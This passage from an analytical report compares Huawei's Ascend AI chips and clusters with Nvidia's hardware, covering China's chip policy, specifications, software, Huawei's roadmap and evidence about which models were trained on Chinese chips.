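Epoch AI explains how this could help Huawei, although it is much less optimistic about the company's prospects. Leading AI developers find where the software is slow by pushing their chips to the limit. The chipmaker fixes those faults and learns what its next chip should do well. Better chips and software help the developers build better models, which expose new faults. Nvidia has benefited from this feedback for years. Epoch thinks Chinese AI companies could create a similar cycle for Huawei, because they are short of computing power and need to get the most out of each chip. They may also be more willing than Western companies to share details of their models with a chipmaker. Epoch considers the cycle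 to be at an early stage and CANN to be years behind CUDA.

Huang's larger fear is that Huawei will expand beyond China. In remarks prepared for a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December 2026, he said that restricting American suppliers could give Huawei a protected home market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards. He urged Congress not to repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G". Huawei became one of the world's main suppliers of that mobile-network technology, and America had no comparable company. The Straits Times reports that Huawei is already exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt.

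Huang directs his argument at Washington, but it applies equally to Beijing's refusals, because a Chinese company that can't get an Nvidia chip is a potential Huawei customer whichever government is responsible. Washington can lift its own controls, but it can't make Beijing accept the chips. Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s its licences covered. In May, Huang said the market would open over time.

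Nvidia's position became less clear in November. Huang resigned amid scrutiny of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer that American authorities were investigating over suspected chip smuggling. On 17 November the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

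The board reinstated Huang six days later, according to NVIDIA. He has since kept to his argument but made it more carefully. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he says that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. He doesn't mention Huawei, and he admits that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough.

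One of Huang's critics, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, notes in The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) that self-interest used to explain his advocacy, since billions of dollars were at stake. That is a good reason to discount his forecasts but a weaker reason to dismiss the mechanism he describes, because Epoch describes much the same one and has no chips to sell.

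### The buyers' view

Chinese internet companies have good reason not to criticise Beijing's policy in public, so their purchases are a better guide to their views than their statements. They have bought, or tried to buy, both Chinese and American chips.

Large internet companies apparently wanted many more H200s than they received. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are among the companies with American clearance to buy the chip. Several large internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne. Each licensed buyer could reportedly purchase up to 75,000. Another 600,000 or so were in storage in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

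Orders for domestic chips are also growing. DeepSeek, the clearest case, is planning a very large Ascend installation, although it still relies largely on Nvidia's chips for training. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese AI companies commonly train their models mostly on Nvidia hardware and use more domestic chips to run them. Epoch observes that Chinese labs use more domestic chips than before but "still reach for Nvidia hardware when they can get it".

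This makes commercial sense. Switching a training system to new hardware is risky, because a fault can waste weeks of work on thousands of chips. Inference is easier to move in stages, and a company can keep its old chips running while it tests the new ones. Buying from Huawei also partly protects a company from another American cut-off and pleases the Chinese government. Nvidia's chips let it keep using its existing software and add capacity while Huawei can't meet demand.

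Some buyers have a further reason not to depend on Huawei. Alibaba and Baidu, the search company, design their own AI chips and compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory. They might welcome Chinese replacements for Nvidia but would prefer that they come from more than one company.

This shows that the largest customers would not have given up Nvidia's chips this quickly by choice. It does not prove that the buyers consider Chinese chips inadequate, because a company short of computing power will take almost any good chip and might order H200s even if Ascend chips were just as good.

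### Where the views part

All sides accept that a single Ascend chip is weaker than Nvidia's best, but they disagree about how much of the gap Huawei can close by linking many chips into a cluster. In a very large SuperPoD, data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links, which can become congested. How much this slows the machine depends on the job and the software. Epoch points out that Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge this, such as how much data can pass between the two halves of the machine.

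Observers also broadly agree that Chinese companies still train their leading models largely on Nvidia hardware, but they disagree about how soon that will change and how much it matters. If most of the computing in China is inference, domestic chips could take over most of it even if training stays on Nvidia hardware. But if China can run advanced models on its own chips and can't train them there, it would still depend on foreign chips for every new generation of models.

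Even Huawei admits to a production shortage. It recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were scarce. It is unclear how fast Chinese factories can expand, especially those that make memory.

The same estimate of Huawei's output could mean a severe shortage or near self-sufficiency, depending on the size of Chinese demand, which gets less attention than it should. Epoch compares Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide sales, but to replace Nvidia in China, domestic chipmakers only have to satisfy Chinese customers. If those customers wanted a tenth as much computing power as Nvidia produces, Huawei's output, at just under 4% of Nvidia's, would cover a little under 40% of their needs. If they wanted a twentieth, it would cover about three-quarters, and other Chinese chipmakers might supply the rest.

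It is unclear whether China can do without foreign chips in the meantime. Beijing is betting that a few years of scarcity will do less harm than continued dependence. That bet is safer if Nvidia chips keep arriving by other routes. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators in December he believed smugglers were bringing them in.

Some of the sharpest disagreements are about policy rather than facts. Trivium and Amodei both think more Nvidia chips would help Chinese AI companies. For that reason, Trivium faults Beijing for refusing the chips, while Amodei wants Washington to block their sale. Huang and Epoch agree that export controls push Chinese developers towards Ascend. Huang sees this as the main drawback of the controls, but Epoch stresses that the controls also make it much harder for Huawei to build Ascend chips.

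President Trump shares the sceptics' view of Chinese technology but not Amodei's conclusion. In a television interview in November he said that nobody could copy Nvidia's most advanced chips, which he would not let the company sell to China. He was willing to let it sell the H200, which he called "semi-obsolete", according to the transcript in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). He and Amodei disagree about how much computing power America should let a rival buy, and better evidence about Huawei's chips would not settle that.

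## How Huawei's chips and clusters compare with Nvidia's

According to published specifications, Huawei's Ascend 950DT outperforms Nvidia's H20 but does only about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. It is much further behind Nvidia's current chips. Huawei's largest clusters have more competitive specifications, but outsiders have little evidence of how well they work.

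### Chip against chip

Chipmakers measure a chip's computing speed in petaflops. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The figure depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number, which is sixteen in the FP16 format, eight in FP8 and four in FP4. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they take up less memory and let the chip do more operations per second. Developers usually train models in sixteen or eight bits and often run the finished models in fewer.

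In the table below, the figures for the 950 come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), the speech in which Huawei's rotating chairman presented the company's roadmap. Those for the 910C come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Huawei's roadmap includes computing speed, memory and links between chips, but not power use. The Nvidia figures are the company's own specifications and exclude the higher speeds it advertises for models that contain many zeros. Epoch AI assumed the prices of the 950DT and B300, and the H20 price is calculated from the roughly $12 billion that Chinese companies spent on about a million of them.

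| Chip | FP16 (petaflops) | FP8 (petaflops) | FP4 (petaflops) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.8 | no support | no support | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | – | – |
| Ascend 950PR | – | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | – | – |
| Ascend 950DT | – | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | – | $20,000 (assumed) |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.3 | no support | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 400 W | about $12,000 |
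| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 2 | no support | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W | – |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 2 | no support | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 700 W | – |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | up to 1,400 W | $40,000 (assumed) |

Chinese regulators said in 2025, with some justification, that domestic chips roughly matched the Nvidia products on sale in China. Huawei's 910C has about five times the H20's FP16 throughput and four-fifths of its memory bandwidth. The 950DT has more than three times the H20's FP8 throughput and the same bandwidth, but only half the H200's throughput and five-sixths of its bandwidth. This is consistent with Beijing taking a firmer line on the H20 than on the H200.

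The B300 leads by a factor of 6.75 in FP4, the comparison Epoch AI stresses, but by 4.5 in FP8, because Nvidia gave it unusually strong FP4 arithmetic. The FP4 figure is more relevant for running models that work well in four bits, but less useful for judging training, which usually needs more precision.

The 950 isn't a clear advance on the 910C either. Epoch counts a 910C as 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as only 0.5, using FP16 for the 910C because it lacks FP8. Huawei shrank the chip's two pieces of silicon from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, probably because smaller pieces are easier to make without defects. The 950's advantages are that it supports FP8 and FP4 and that its links to other chips are 2.5 times as fast.

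### Why Huawei split the 950 in two

The 950PR and 950DT have the same processor but different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR, which has cheaper, slower memory, for prefill and for recommendation systems, which choose the products or videos to show people. Xu said these two uses have similar needs. Huawei designed the 950DT, which has faster memory, for decode and training.

With a model of 10 billion one-byte parameters, the 950PR and 950DT can each read a 2,000-token prompt in about 0.04 seconds. But for a single user, the 950PR can write at most 160 tokens per second, and the 950DT at most 400. A data centre can use the 950PR to read prompts and pass the results to the 950DT, which writes the answers, so that it pays for fast memory only in the chips that write.

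Huawei and Epoch disagree about what the cheaper memory is. Xu called it a "proprietary, low-cost HBM", which Huawei has named HiBL 1.0. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times says the 950 is Huawei's first AI accelerator with memory chips designed in-house. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* points out that the company has not explained how it makes or packages this memory.

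Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops, than to HBM. In a purported picture of the chip, the memory modules are too far from the processor for HBM, which has to be right beside it. The 950PR also has only half the bandwidth of the 910C for the same amount of memory. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026, when CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could produce plenty of LPDDR but not nearly enough HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips.

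Epoch is probably right that the 950PR's memory isn't HBM in the usual sense. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 reaches the same 1.6 terabytes per second with ordinary graphics memory, so the bandwidth doesn't require HBM. But the picture may not be genuine, and Epoch allows that CXMT could have made a custom design between HBM and LPDDR. If the memory is close to LPDDR, Huawei can make 950PRs without using up its scarce HBM.

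The RTX Pro 6000 also matches the 950PR's 2 petaflops in FP4, so Epoch considers it a closer counterpart than the B300. In September 2025, Beijing told companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a weakened version of that product for the Chinese market. Huawei therefore had a plausible substitute for prefill ready within about six months of the order.

### What the money buys

At Epoch's assumed prices, the B300 delivers 13,500 teraflops in FP4 for $40,000, or 0.34 teraflops per dollar. The 950DT delivers 2,000 for $20,000, or 0.10 per dollar. The B300 therefore provides about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar in FP4, and 2.25 times as much in FP8. Both chips provide 0.2 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth per dollar, so a service that spends most of its time writing long answers could get similar value from either.

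The 950DT's price is very uncertain, because The Straits Times did not report the price before Huawei's 60% increase. If the $20,000 is the old price, the new one is $32,000. The B300 would then provide 5.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar and 1.6 times as much bandwidth.

These sums leave out electricity, networking and software. They also assume that a buyer can choose between the chips, but a Chinese company cannot lawfully buy the B300.

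### How the clusters work

Huawei and Nvidia both use their fastest links to connect chips within a group and slower networks to connect the groups. They differ most in how many chips they put in each group.

Nvidia's Blackwell rack, the NVL72, holds 72 chips. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others and receive as much, even when all 72 do so at once. The chips are close enough together to be connected with copper cables. Outside the rack, the speed falls to 100 gigabytes per second per chip, according to Epoch AI, so programmers try to keep heavy communication within the rack.

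Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, from 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, with copper inside each rack and optical fibre between them. Each chip has about 400 gigabytes per second of bandwidth in each direction, and, as in Nvidia's rack, all the chips can communicate at full speed at once. The machine delivers about 300 petaflops in FP16, compared with about 180 for the first Blackwell rack, so Huawei gets 1.7 times the arithmetic from more than five times as many chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that Huawei's machine uses about four times as much power as Nvidia's, which works out to more than twice as much electricity per operation.

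The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is far larger, with up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. Huawei puts 64 chips in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group of 1,024 chips, and connects eight of those groups through another layer of switches. The full machine has 160 cabinets and covers 1,000 square metres. Each chip can send 1 terabyte per second into the network, but data isn't guaranteed to reach every other chip at that speed.

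To guarantee that speed, Huawei would need enough switches and fibre to carry every chip's traffic across the whole machine at once. If half the chips sent data to the other half at full speed, the middle of the network would have to carry 4,096 terabytes per second. Huawei hasn't published the network's actual capacity. If it were only a quarter of the required amount, for example, each chip's speed would drop to 250 gigabytes per second, less than in the older CloudMatrix.

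Nvidia could build such a machine too, but Epoch says Nvidia has less reason to because its stronger chips can do more of the work within a single rack.

#### Which work suits them

Large SuperPoDs are best suited to jobs that keep most heavy traffic between neighbouring chips or send only small messages to distant ones. One example is running a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to just a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. With the experts spread over more chips, each chip stores and runs fewer of them, which helps make up for the weakness of the individual chips. The chips exchange many messages, but Huawei says that 96% of these are only two bytes long, so the number of messages a chip can handle matters more than the bandwidth of its links. Large SuperPoDs are much less suited to jobs that repeatedly move large blocks of data between distant racks.

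Huawei's software also has more to manage. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's developers can run many large jobs on a few racks that behave alike, whereas Huawei's have to divide the same work among thousands of chips, schedule it and recover when parts fail.

Huawei's engineers reported in a 2025 paper that the smaller machine, the CloudMatrix 384, read 6,688 tokens per second per chip and wrote 1,943 when running DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek had earlier reported writing about 1,850 per second per chip on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for China. The tests weren't equivalent, because DeepSeek's figure was an average over real traffic and Huawei tested its own machine. Huawei's result is still plausible, because writing speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which is nearly the same on the two chips.

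That result may not hold for the 8,192-chip machine. Xu promised that it would process 4.91 million tokens per second in training and 19.6 million in inference, but those were projections made a year before its planned release.

#### What Huawei has built so far

Huawei first showed the Atlas 950 publicly in Shanghai in July 2026, according to *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (Li, 2026). The machine on display had 1,024 chips and 1 exaflop (1,000 petaflops) of FP8 arithmetic, an eighth of the full design (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会*). Huawei had scheduled the full version for the fourth quarter of 2026. It also planned to rent out Ascend 950 clusters through its cloud service from 30 September in China and 30 November abroad, according to *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (TechNode, 2026).

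Reports disagree about which chip is in the more than 1,000 SuperPoDs that Huawei has deployed. 董 writes that they use the Ascend 950, while TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) says that they use the 910C and that the 950 machines have only entered commercial use. TechNode is more likely to be right. A thousand machines with 384 chips each would need 384,000 910Cs, which fits Epoch's production estimates. A thousand with 1,024 chips each would need about a million 950s, roughly as many as Epoch expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

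Xu claimed in 2025 that the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's next rack, which has 72 Rubin chips. But the Atlas 950 would need 114 times as many chips, so by Huawei's own comparison, each Rubin has about 17 times the computing power of a 950DT.

#### The cost in power

Long-distance links increase electricity use because devices at both ends have to convert signals between electricity and light. In September 2026 Huawei announced the Atlas 960E, a 4,096-chip SuperPoD that puts these converters close to the processors. Huawei (2026) says that 5,500 of its new units replace 48,000 conventional optical modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 134 watts per chip, and enough in total to power all the B300s in five Nvidia racks.

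The Atlas 960E also uses half as many chips as the full Atlas 950 to deliver the same 8 exaflops in FP8. Stronger chips reduce the networking problem, so Huawei can't rely on larger clusters alone.

### CANN and CUDA

Software strongly affects how much of a chip's computing power a developer can use. SemiAnalysis ran a model on the same Nvidia rack with two serving programs and got 1,920 tokens per second per chip from one and 9,228 from the other, according to figures cited by Epoch AI. That nearly fivefold difference is larger than the gap in FP8 performance between Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B300.

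Like CUDA, CANN includes a compiler, libraries of routines and tools for communication between chips. Huawei released it in 2018, eleven years after CUDA, and far fewer people have used it and found its faults. Most developers write models in PyTorch, a toolkit that works with both systems, so a standard model may need few changes to run on Ascend. The specialised routines that leading labs write for speed are harder to move, because they depend on the details of the chip and developers have to rewrite and tune them.

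Earlier Ascend chips made that especially hard. They applied each instruction to a whole block of numbers at once, a method called SIMD. It uses silicon efficiently, but the programmer has to arrange the data into suitable blocks. With CUDA, a programmer writes instructions for a single thread, and the chip runs thousands of threads in parallel on different data. The 950 supports both methods. Huawei devoted some silicon to this even while shrinking the chip, which suggests it considered programming a serious weakness.

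The 950 can also fetch data from memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512. When a program needs 128-byte pieces from scattered locations, older Ascend chips waste three-quarters of each fetch, which the 950 avoids. Both changes should make CUDA programs easier to convert to run on Ascend, though neither lets them run unaltered.

Huawei is also opening its CANN software to outside programmers. It set up a technical steering committee in September 2025, according to Huawei's *Ascend* (2025), and by early 2026 it said it had fully open-sourced CANN, with support for PyTorch, Triton and vLLM (Huawei, 2026). "Fully" may be an overstatement, since Xu's original plan was to publish only the compiler's interfaces, not the compiler itself. Still, a lab that finds a slow routine can now often fix it without waiting for Huawei.

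Some evidence suggests that use by Chinese labs improves the software. Xu said customers raised many problems with Ascend after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and Huawei decided to open up CANN in response. It is less clear whether this will make CANN competitive. DeepSeek had to give up an attempt to train a model on Ascend even with help from Huawei's engineers.

### The roadmap to 2028

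In September 2026 Huawei moved up the release of its next-generation chip, the Ascend 960, which it had planned for the fourth quarter of 2027. It now plans to release the 960DT, for decode and training, in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, as Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026) also reports. The Ascend 970 is still due in 2028, followed by the 980 in 2029.

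The 960PR may also be more powerful than Huawei first planned. Its FP4 performance is twice what observers had expected, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. The totals for Huawei's largest cluster also suggest this. Xu announced 60 exaflops in FP4 for 15,488 chips, whereas Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, gives 120, or nearly 8 petaflops per chip instead of 4. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, cautions that some of the company's numbers still need a datasheet to support them.

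The table compares each Huawei chip with the Nvidia chip due to be on sale at the time. Figures for 2027 onwards are plans or estimates.

| Date | Huawei and Nvidia chips | FP4 petaflops | Nvidia's lead | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 950PR, B300 | 2, 13.5 | 6.8× | 1.6, 8 | 5× |
| Late 2026 | 950DT, Rubin | 2, 35 | 17.5× | 4, 22 | 5.5× |
| Early 2027 | 960DT, Rubin | 4, 35 | 8.8× | 9.6, 22 | 2.3× |
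| Third quarter of 2027 | 960PR, Rubin | about 8, 35 | about 4.5× | –, 22 | – |
| Late 2028 | 970, Rubin Ultra | 8, 38 | 4.8× | 14.4, 31 | 2.2× |

On paper, the gap widens sharply with Rubin and narrows again in 2027 if Huawei keeps to its new dates. By late 2028 Nvidia's lead could be somewhat smaller than in early 2026. Epoch AI is more pessimistic about Huawei, but it wrote before the schedule change. It put the 2027 gap at 17.5 times by comparing Rubin with the 950. It also expected no Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, from late 2024, until the 970 in late 2028. If the 960PR does reach 8 petaflops, Huawei will come close to the B200 in FP4 more than a year earlier than that, with a lag of less than three years instead of about four.

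The last row is not a reliable comparison. Epoch's estimates for Rubin Ultra range from 35 to 70 petaflops, and the upper end would put Nvidia almost nine times ahead. Nvidia also plans to start shipping its following generation, Feynman, in 2028. And Huawei's launch date is not necessarily when it can deliver chips in quantity.

Huawei also has to get most of its improvement from packaging, because its manufacturing process will barely change. Epoch expects the 960 to have about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, the same as the 950, and the 970 to have only 20% more. Rubin's process fits about 224 million. Packages with more silicon are riskier to make, since any faulty piece or connection can ruin the whole product.

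### LogicFolding

LogicFolding, Huawei's long-term way around this limit, splits a processor's circuits between two layers of silicon and joins the layers face to face through tiny copper pads. This fits more transistors into the same area. It also shortens some wires, because signals can pass to the other layer instead of crossing the chip, so the chip can run faster or use less power.

Stacking could also help with memory. Data normally enters a processor through its edges, so doubling a chip's length and width quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge available for data. If Huawei can bond memory directly onto the processor, data can come in across the whole surface.

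Huawei is starting with phone chips. It reports that its first folded Kirin processor, from 2026, has 54% more transistors per unit of area, uses 41% less power and runs up to 13% faster. Epoch AI points out that Huawei measured the power saving with the chip slowed down and the speed gain at full voltage, so the chip doesn't achieve both at once.

AI accelerators are much harder to stack than phone processors. A phone processor uses perhaps 10 watts, while an accelerator uses hundreds, and the heat has to escape through the layers. Accelerators are also larger, so each one is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch's example, a defect rate that leaves 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips working would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips working. If a factory stacks two chips at random, both work about half the time for the phone chip and only 1% or 2% of the time for the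 large one. A manufacturer can avoid much of the loss from random pairing by testing the chips first and bonding only good ones, but it can't avoid the low yield of the large chips themselves.

China has some advantages here. Its packaging companies have decades of experience, the memory maker YMTC already bonds layers in this way, and export controls don't cover most of the tools needed for two layers. But they cover some of the tools for three or more layers, and Huawei may need that many to reach its 2031 target of matching the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process.

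Nvidia would probably still be ahead when the first folded Ascend, the 990, arrives in 2030. Epoch expects the two layers of Nvidia's Feynman, made with a 1.6 nm process, to hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre in 2028. Huawei's targets for its phone chips are 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031, so it would still be below Feynman's expected density in 2031 even if LogicFolding arrives on time and works on large chips.

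## Which models have been trained and run on Chinese chips

Around the time of the May 2026 ban, some commentators claimed that leading Chinese labs were launching frontier models (models close to the best in the world) trained on Chinese chips. For DeepSeek, the best known of those labs, the claim went beyond the evidence. Several other Chinese companies have since reported training large models entirely on domestic chips, including one with 1.6 trillion parameters, but outsiders can't verify these reports. The evidence that Chinese chips can run finished models for paying customers is much stronger.

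### What counts as training on Chinese chips

A lab can use Chinese chips to run a finished model, post-train an existing one, pre-train a small model or pre-train a frontier model. Headlines tend to call the last three "training", although they differ greatly in difficulty.

Serving a model is easiest because its parameters stay fixed. An operator can spread users over many separate groups of chips and, if one chip fails, rerun a few requests on another.

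Post-training changes the parameters, so the chips also have to work backwards through the model to calculate each adjustment, which takes far more memory. AdamW, a common training method, keeps three extra four-byte numbers for every parameter: a precise copy of it and two running averages that guide the next adjustment. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, these numbers take up 19.2 terabytes, the full memory of 150 Ascend 910Cs. But a post-training run can be short, and it starts from a model that already works.

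Pre-training means training a model from scratch. A lab can pre-train a small model on a modest cluster and start again if the run goes wrong. A frontier model takes thousands of chips working in sync for weeks or months, and a single slow chip or link delays all the others.

Failures also become more frequent as the cluster grows. If each chip failed on average once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, a cluster of 128 chips would run for about 16 days between failures, and one of 8,192 chips for about six hours. Engineers therefore save the model's state regularly and return to the last copy when something breaks. Software faults that corrupt the arithmetic without stopping the job can be worse, because they may spoil days of work before anyone notices.

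Nobody can tell from a finished model which chips trained it, so outsiders rely on the developer's word and any technical details it publishes. Beijing's policy gives Chinese companies a reason to advertise domestic chips and to say little about any Nvidia chips they used, especially ones they smuggled in or rented abroad.

### DeepSeek's failed attempt in 2025

DeepSeek tried to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 model, on Ascend chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, news emerged in August 2025 that DeepSeek had not completed a successful training run, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek reportedly blamed unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in CANN. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

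This account is secondhand, but the problems it describes are the ones that make large training runs hard. They are much less serious in inference, and DeepSeek had already found the 910C usable for that, with about 60% of the H100's performance in its earlier tests.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its next major model, in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. The smaller version, V4-Flash, has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion. It estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was three to six months behind that of the best closed models.

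DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), states that the company validated one technique on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. Some coverage made broader claims. An article on the Hangzhou government's website, *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips*, calls V4 a "symbolic break from Nvidia reliance", and Tom's Hardware describes V4-Pro as the first DeepSeek model built around Ascend from the outset.

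The technique speeds up mixture-of-experts models. Each token's data goes to the chips that hold the experts chosen for it, and those chips do two rounds of arithmetic and send the results back. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups, called waves, so that the chips can compute with one wave while they receive data for the next and return results from the previous one. General inference ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as it did with strong software that lacked the technique, and jobs that need quick responses ran up to 1.96 times as fast.

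These speedups are for inference, and they compare one program with another rather than Ascend with Nvidia. DeepSeek gave a single range for both platforms and initially published only the CUDA version of the code. The result shows that DeepSeek was doing serious engineering on Ascend, but not that it trained V4 there.

The report also helps explain why V4 suits Huawei's hardware. DeepSeek calculates that for V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of link bandwidth can support about 6.1 teraflops of computing without communication slowing it down. By that rule, an Ascend 950DT, with 1,000 teraflops in FP8, needs only about 160 gigabytes per second. Its links can carry 1,000, so they could still handle this traffic if congestion cut their speed to a quarter. Nvidia's B300 does 4.5 times as much arithmetic and needs about 730 of its 900 gigabytes per second.

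DeepSeek probably trained mainly on Nvidia chips, since much of the remaining engineering in the report is specific to them. It wrote a replacement for Nvidia's standard library for matrix arithmetic, and matched its programming tools to Nvidia's compiler so that it could check new routines against handwritten CUDA code. It also wanted bit-for-bit identical results across pre-training, post-training and inference, which would have been much harder with the work split between two makers' chips.

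Huawei says that its chips did part of V4-Flash's training. A US official has claimed that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips that Washington doesn't allow in China. Both claims could be true, because "part" could mean anything from a short post-training run to a large share of the pre-training, and the official's claim doesn't rule out some training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Neither claim is good evidence that DeepSeek had pre-trained a frontier model on Chinese chips by May 2026.

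### Post-training V4-Pro in Shenzhen

On 5 June 2026 the Shenzhen city government announced that a team had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, updating all the model's parameters instead of training a small add-on. The team included Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other research institutions in the city, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). Tom's Hardware was sceptical because the announcement gave no benchmark results, running time, measure of efficiency or comparison with Nvidia.

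*SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a July technical paper from the Loop Area Institute, reports benchmark results and efficiency figures. The researchers trained V4-Pro and V4-Flash on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 to solve problems in operations research, the mathematics of tasks such as scheduling and transport. They first continued the pre-training with texts on the subject, mixed with general material to keep the models from losing other skills. They then used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked answers.

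#### How the team made it faster

With the public software recipe, V4-Pro's own calculations used only 11.67% of the chips' peak arithmetic, a share known as utilisation. Communication took up 52% of the chips' working time. Traffic to and from the experts made up just 14.5% of this communication time, which the team credits to the machine's fast links. Most of the communication time went on combining results from chips that shared a layer or worked on different data, and on passing work from one group of layers to the next.

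V4's method of handling long texts caused a separate problem. The model selects relevant pieces of earlier text instead of comparing every piece with every other, which reduces the arithmetic but makes the chip collect data from scattered places in memory. The routine that does this in the backward pass took 17% of the computing time, more than any other, while the arithmetic units it relies on were busy less than 10% of the time. Older Ascend chips are weak at this kind of work, but the 950 should do better because it can fetch data from memory in smaller pieces.

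The team reorganised the work so that fewer chips shared each layer, and did more of the communication during computing. It moved AdamW's extra numbers into the host computers' memory and fetched them in pieces, loading one while the chip updated another. It also merged long chains of tiny operations into single routines, one of which ran 8.9 times as fast as before. An AI agent called AuraKernel rewrote other slow routines, although it made the worst one only about 1.2 times as fast.

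Together these changes raised utilisation to 34.22%, 2.9 times what the same hardware achieved with the public recipe. The gain shows how much performance an Ascend user can lose without expert tuning, but not how the cost compares with Nvidia's.

#### What it implies for pre-training

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. If a 910C uses 34.22% of its 0.8 petaflops, it can train V4-Pro on roughly 930 tokens per second. At that rate, 1,000 chips would need about 410 days to process the model's 33 trillion pre-training tokens, and 8,192 chips would need about 50 days. At the original utilisation, the 8,192 chips would need about 147 days.

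These estimates ignore the arithmetic for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. They also assume that a large cluster is as efficient as a small one and never stops, so real runs would take longer. A cluster of several thousand 910Cs clearly has enough raw computing power to pre-train a model like V4-Pro, but whether it can keep running for that long is less certain.

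The team's detailed evidence on stability comes from a run of V4-Flash on 128 processors, which completed 800 steps without skipping any or producing invalid numbers. The run processed at most 840 million tokens, about 0.003% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train the same model. It may have used only 64 complete chips. *SLAI T-Rex* lists each processor as having 64 gigabytes of memory, half of what a 910C has, so it seems to count the chip's two pieces of silicon separately. If the Shenzhen government counts the same way, its 1,000 chips were 500 complete ones.

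The training raised V4-Pro's average score on four operations-research benchmarks from 70.2% to 77.3%, and V4-Flash's from 60.5% to 71.8%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini at 67.8%. The gains are good evidence that the chips did the calculations correctly, but they reflect the choice of training data more than the hardware, and the benchmarks cover only one narrow subject.

The project also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. DeepSeek relied heavily on this method when post-training V4, and the Shenzhen team lists it as future work. According to Feng, the government's post said that the project let a model reflect on its own answers and adjust. That may mislead readers, because the team changed the model's parameters only by training it on texts and worked answers.

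### Companies that report full pre-training

In *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, Shen (2026) lists five models trained on local chips and reports that a growing number of Chinese labs are experimenting with domestic chips for earlier phases of training. The list includes DeepSeek's V4-Pro, probably because of the Shenzhen project. If so, "trained on local chips" includes a model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained, most likely on Nvidia hardware.

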